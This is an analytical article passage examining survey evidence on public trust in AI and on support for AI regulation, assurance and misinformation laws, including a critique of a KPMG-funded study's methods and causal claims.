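News coverage could have had a similar effect, since after ChatGPT's release people could read about hallucinations, deepfakes and threats to jobs whether or not they used AI. This would help explain why attitudes worsened toward applications that few people had experienced, and in countries where use barely grew. But the published comparison includes no measure of how much people had read or heard about AI, so this explanation is no better tested than the researchers' own.

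Employees may also have lost confidence in how their employers manage AI. They reported less organisational support for responsible use in nine of the 17 countries, and in Finland the average fell from 4.6 to 3.8. That could have reduced trust at work in some countries, but it does not explain the largest falls, since perceived support stayed at 5.1 in Brazil and rose from 3.4 to 3.6 in Japan.

People may also have understood the question differently over time, even though its wording stayed the same. In 2022, "AI systems" may have made them think of voice assistants and film recommendations. By the end of 2024, many would have thought of chatbots. Part of the decline could therefore come from people rating a different technology, rather than losing trust in the same one.

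Two surveys cannot separate these explanations, because AI use, publicity about AI and the technology itself all changed between the two dates. Researchers could learn more by following the same people over time and comparing those who began to use AI with those who did not. Surveys at more than two dates would also help by showing when attitudes changed.

### What has happened since 2024?

The market research company Ipsos has tracked attitudes to AI every year. Its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, reports that attitudes shifted suddenly between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared, and have changed little since. If the Melbourne team's measures followed the same path, most of the change between 2022 and 2024 had happened by 2023.

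That timing suggests publicity is a better explanation than experience, though it doesn't settle the question. If people had gradually learned AI's limits by using it, their attitudes should have kept changing as use spread. But some people gained first-hand experience quickly, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months.

Ipsos, unlike the Melbourne team, asks whether AI makes people "excited" or "nervous". In 2026, nearly equal numbers gave each answer, and people often gave both. The 2025 study found a similar balance across its 47 countries. The regional pattern was also similar, with people in Asia and Latin America more likely to be excited and people in Europe and North America more likely to be nervous.

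Ipsos also found that 54 percent of people thought products and services using AI had changed their lives in the past three to five years, while 66 percent expected a greater impact in the next three to five. Attitudes have stayed fairly steady even though most people expect AI to affect them more. The Ipsos results suggest that the rise in worry has lasted. But people can be nervous about AI and still rely on it, so the results don't show whether willingness to rely on AI has recovered or fallen further since the end of 2024.

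## What rules and safeguards do people want?

In the 17 countries surveyed twice, 71 percent of people said AI regulation was needed in both 2022 and 2024, while trust in AI fell. Across all 47 countries in the 2025 study, 70 percent said regulation was needed, 17 percent disagreed and 13 percent were unsure. Support was highest in Finland (86 percent) and lowest in India (48 percent), the only country without a majority in favor.

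People were more divided on existing rules. Gillespie and colleagues asked them to rate four statements: that AI regulation is adequate, that current law helps to make the use of AI safe, that governance processes are sufficient to protect against problems, and that there are enough safeguards "to make me feel comfortable" with AI. On average, 43 percent agreed, 38 percent disagreed and 19 percent were neutral. Although slightly more people agreed than disagreed, the researchers group the neutral responses with the disagreement and conclude that regulation is falling short of public expectations. That conclusion fits advanced economies, where 37 percent agreed, better than emerging ones, where 55 percent did. Agreement ranged from 73 percent in India to 23 percent in Finland, Japan and New Zealand.

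The 70 percent who said regulation is needed is not the share of people who want more rules than they have now. Someone who is content with present law could agree, meaning that AI should have rules, or disagree, meaning that it already has enough. Since 43 percent said present safeguards are adequate, and 70 and 43 add up to 113, roughly 13 percent or more must have given both answers. The second reading may explain the answers in India, where satisfaction with existing safeguards was highest and most people said there was already too much AI regulation. Most people in Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also said there was too much, compared with only 20 percent in advanced economies.

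### Judging laws without knowing of any

Eighty-three percent of the people who judged these safeguards were not aware of any law, regulation or government policy that applied to AI in their country. Awareness ranged from 5 percent in the Czech Republic to 49 percent in China, and it was higher among people with AI training. Actual awareness may be lower, because respondents reported it themselves and did not have to name a law.

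If 43 percent consider the safeguards adequate and only 17 percent know of any, then at least

43 − 17 = 26 percent

of people judged them adequate without knowing of one. That is about three in five of those who were satisfied. (The sum is approximate, because the 43 percent is an average over four statements.) In the Czech Republic, where 36 percent were satisfied, the same subtraction gives 31 percent, or nearly all of them.

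These people may have assumed that general laws on privacy, consumer protection or medical safety also cover AI, which is often true. But people who answer without knowing the law may also be expressing a broader attitude, such as confidence in the government or a good opinion of AI.

The European Union's AI Act, a comprehensive law that sets stricter rules for riskier uses, entered into force in August 2024, a few months before the survey. Yet Gillespie and colleagues found that people in the countries it covers were no more aware of AI regulation, and no more likely to consider it adequate, than people in other advanced economies. They point out that the Act's first obligations did not apply until 2 February 2025, after the survey ended. That is a fair explanation, but it means that the adequacy scores are a poor measure of the quality of a country's laws. In Germany, the share who considered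 the safeguards adequate fell from 41 to 31 percent between 2022 and 2024, the period in which the EU passed the Act.

### Who should regulate, and who can use AI well?

Nearly every option for who should regulate AI had majority support. International law had the most, at 76 percent, followed by joint regulation by industry, government and existing regulators (71 percent), regulation by government or existing regulators (69 percent), regulation by the industry itself (65 percent) and a new independent regulator (64 percent). Support for international law ranged from 60 to 86 percent across countries.

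Respondents rated each option separately rather than choosing between them. The results show that few people object to any of these arrangements, but they are weaker evidence for the researchers' claim that people prefer government regulation to an independent regulator. That claim is based on a gap of five points.

A separate question asked how much confidence people had in different institutions to develop and use AI in the public's best interests.

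| Confidence in institutions (percent) | Advanced: high | Advanced: at least moderate | Emerging: high | Emerging: at least moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutions | 50 | 85 | 58 | 88 |
| Healthcare institutions | 41 | 78 | 47 | 80 |
| Big technology companies | 30 | 64 | 55 | 84 |
| Commercial organisations | 23 | 60 | 39 | 75 |
| Government | 26 | 58 | 39 | 65 |

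Counting "moderate" confidence, governments came last in both groups of economies, although most people want them to regulate AI. These results are compatible because a person can doubt that a ministry would run an AI system well and still want it to set rules for companies. The survey did not measure confidence in governments as regulators, which would have been more useful to lawmakers.

### Misinformation and elections

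The strongest demand in the study is for action against false content made with AI. Eighty-eight percent of people agreed that there should be laws to prevent the spread of AI-generated misinformation, 86 percent wanted stronger fact-checking by news and social media companies, and 86 percent wanted companies to make sure that people can tell when content is AI-generated, for example by watermarking it. Gillespie and colleagues report an average of 87 percent across the three answers.

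The share who wanted all three measures must be between 60 and 86 percent. It would be 60 percent if everyone who declined to support one measure supported the other two (100 − 12 − 14 − 14 = 60). The true figure is probably near the top of the range, since people who want one measure tend to want the others.

The worry behind these answers is widespread. Seventy percent said they found it hard to trust information online because they did not know whether it was real or AI-generated, and 64 percent were concerned that AI-generated content or bots were manipulating elections. Only 47 percent felt confident they could identify AI-generated misinformation. These figures measure concern and are not evidence that AI has changed any election result. The statement about online information also combined distrust with one reason for it, so people who distrust the internet for reasons that predate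 AI could not answer precisely.

None of the three proposals mentioned a drawback. A law against misinformation requires someone to decide what is false, and it may also restrict satire, honest mistakes or criticism of the government. A label restricts speech much less because it leaves the content in place. If respondents had been weighing the effect on free speech, we would expect labels to be more popular than laws, but laws had slightly more support. Most people were probably agreeing that misinformation is bad and that someone should act. A legislator could take the 88 percent as support for working on the problem, but not for any particular bill.

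### Does support survive a trade-off?

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a Gallup survey in which 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Nine percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Support for maintaining rules was high among both Democrats (88 percent) and Republicans (79 percent). Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind.

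International cooperation did less well. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that support for cooperation fell from 47 to 34 percent when it would require the United States to cede control, in a survey of 2,036 people by Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. The 2025 study, in which 76 percent favoured international law, attached no such condition to its question. The numbers are not directly comparable, because the questions differ in other ways and Fathom's survey covers a single country. But the fall within Fathom's survey suggests that support for international rules depends heavily on what a country must give up for them.

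Support for safety rules seems to depend on what people would have to give up for them. Slower development may not feel like much of a loss to people who already find AI's progress too fast, as 64 percent of Americans do, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). In the same poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. Americans therefore seem to firmly support safety rules, at least in general terms.

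EU lawmakers have since amended the AI Act, in 2026, to delay some of its rules, partly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new timetable. Rules for a list of high-risk uses will apply from December 2027, and rules for high-risk AI in regulated products from August 2028. The listed uses include software that sorts job applications, so Europeans surveyed about human resources AI will have waited about three years for the main rules on it.

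Other parts of the Act already apply. Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring, took effect in February 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists a ninth ban, from December 2026, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) considers the Act too demanding and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real".

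### Assurance, and KPMG's interest in it

Besides law, the researchers asked about assurance mechanisms, steps an organisation can take to show that its AI deserves trust. Each question began "I would be more willing to trust an AI system if…".

| Assurance mechanism | Agree (percent) |
|---|---|
| People can opt out of having their data used | 86 |
| The organisation monitors accuracy and reliability | 84 |
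| The organisation trains employees in responsible use | 84 |
| Humans can correct, override or challenge the output | 84 |
| Laws, regulations or policies govern responsible use | 84 |
| The system adheres to international AI standards | 83 |
| It is clear who is accountable if something goes wrong | 82 |
| An independent third party assures the system | 74 |

The average is 83 percent. In the 17 repeated countries, it rose from 72 percent in 2022 to 80 percent in 2024. Gillespie and colleagues report an increase in all 17, but their appendix shows a fall in Brazil, from 5.9 to 5.6 on the seven-point scale. They also give the 2022 average as 5.0 in the text, but the country figures average 5.3, which would make the rise 0.3 points instead of the published 0.6.

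These answers are predictions about a hypothetical system. It is hard to think of a reason to trust AI less because someone monitors its accuracy, so high agreement was likely. A person can also become "more willing" to trust a system and still not trust it, for example by moving from "completely unwilling" to "unwilling". It would be more informative to run an experiment that describes the same system to two randomly chosen groups, mentions an assurance mechanism to only one, and compares their trust.

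KPMG, which helped to pay for the study, stands to benefit from its message to organisations that assurance builds trust, because the firm sells this kind of assurance. KPMG Australia advertises "AI Assurance services" that include governance frameworks, model monitoring and control testing. According to Inside Public Accounting's *KPMG Launches AI Trust Services* (2025), the firm had launched a wider range of AI trust services by 12 May 2025, about two weeks after the study appeared. In September its US firm added "formal, independent assurance" over AI systems, as CPA Practice Advisor's *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings* reports.

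However, the university team ran the analysis and published the finding that independent third-party assurance, the one closest to an accounting firm's traditional business, was the least persuasive of the eight mechanisms. The researchers had also asked about assurance in 2022, so they did not add the topic for the 2025 launches, and the timing alone is not evidence of influence.

But this reply is incomplete, because KPMG's services also cover several of the more popular mechanisms, including monitoring and compliance with regulation, so the firm benefits from the high average too. The study's executive summary says that four in five people would be more willing to trust AI with assurance mechanisms in place, and lists third-party assurance as an example. The 74 percent figure for third-party assurance appears only in the detailed chart.

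Independent checks may be more popular than this suggests. In the Gallup survey, 72 percent of Americans said independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release, compared with 48 percent for the government and 37 percent for the companies. Gallup's respondents were choosing who should do the testing, and "independent experts" may sound more appealing than "an independent third party".

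### Do good institutions create trust?

Gillespie and colleagues argue that institutions matter more for trust in AI than anything else they measured. Their evidence is a structural equation model, which estimates the strength of associations among several attitudes at once. In this model, four drivers lead to trust and trust leads to acceptance of AI. The drivers are also directly linked to acceptance.

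The first driver, institutions, combines the belief that current safeguards are adequate with confidence in organisations to use AI in the public interest. The others are the benefits people expect from AI, their knowledge of it (including training and the ability to use it) and their concern about its risks. "Trust" in the model combines the trust scale with perceived trustworthiness, which the study otherwise treats separately.

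Each link has a standardised coefficient. The coefficient of .62 from institutions to trust means that if two people differ by one standard deviation in their view of institutions but are alike on the other drivers, the model predicts a difference of .62 standard deviations in their trust. The coefficient from trust to acceptance is .43. To find the total association between institutions and acceptance, we multiply along the route that passes through trust and add the direct link:

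.62 × .43 + .17 ≈ .44.

The same calculation for the other drivers gives these totals:

| Driver | Link to trust | Direct link to acceptance | Total link to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | .62 | .17 | .44 |
| Expected benefits | .23 | .22 | .32 |
| Knowledge | .11 | .12 | .17 |
| Concern about risks | −.08 | −.05 | −.08 |

Institutions are by far the strongest predictor of trust in AI, but their lead over benefits is much smaller for acceptance. Concern about risks adds little to the prediction of either once the model includes the other predictors. Together, the predictors explain 79 percent of the variation in trust and 72 percent in acceptance.

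The direction of the arrows is an assumption, because all the data come from one survey at one time. A person who already trusts AI may conclude that the safeguards are adequate. The model fits the data well, meaning that it closely reproduces the correlations between answers, but a model with some arrows reversed can often fit equally well. Gillespie and colleagues found similar results in their previous survey and take this as a sign of robustness. The similar results show that the associations are stable, but a second survey of the same kind cannot establish which attitude came first.

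Some of the association may also come from overlap between the survey questions. Anyone who agrees that there are enough safeguards to make them "feel comfortable" with AI has come close to saying that they trust it. Another item in the same group is that current law helps ensure AI use is safe, while the trustworthiness scale includes the statement that AI applications are "safe and secure to use". Confidence that companies and governments will use AI well is also a form of trust, in the people behind the system. When a predictor and an outcome overlap like this, the overlap accounts for part of a high coefficient. Rerunning the model without the "comfortable" item would be useful.

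Low awareness of the law makes a causal reading even harder. If most people don't know of any laws on AI, their view of the safeguards can hardly come mainly from the content of those laws, and a better law would not change that view if nobody heard about it. Gillespie and colleagues recognise part of this problem and advise governments to publicise their rules as well as improve them.

Changes over time provide a rough check. Across the 17 countries surveyed more than once, the correlation between the change in how adequate people think the safeguards are and the change in their willingness to rely on AI is 0.30, calculated from the rounded averages in the appendix. It is 0.50 without Japan, where people came to see the safeguards as slightly more adequate but trust fell sharply. The two tended to move together, as the researchers would expect, but with so few countries a correlation of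 0.30 could easily be due to chance. Both answers would also have moved together if people had become more or less favourable to AI in general.

In their notes on method, Gillespie and colleagues write that causality "cannot and should not be inferred" from these data. Yet in the main text they call the predictors "drivers", describe their "influence" and "impact", and use the model to recommend regulation and training as pathways to trust. The recommendations may be right, but the model shows only that people who think well of the institutions around AI also tend to trust AI.

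The EU's AI Act could allow a better test of whether effective regulation builds trust, with the survey's European results as a baseline. If it does build trust, trust should rise in EU countries relative to similar countries elsewhere as the rules take effect and people learn about them.
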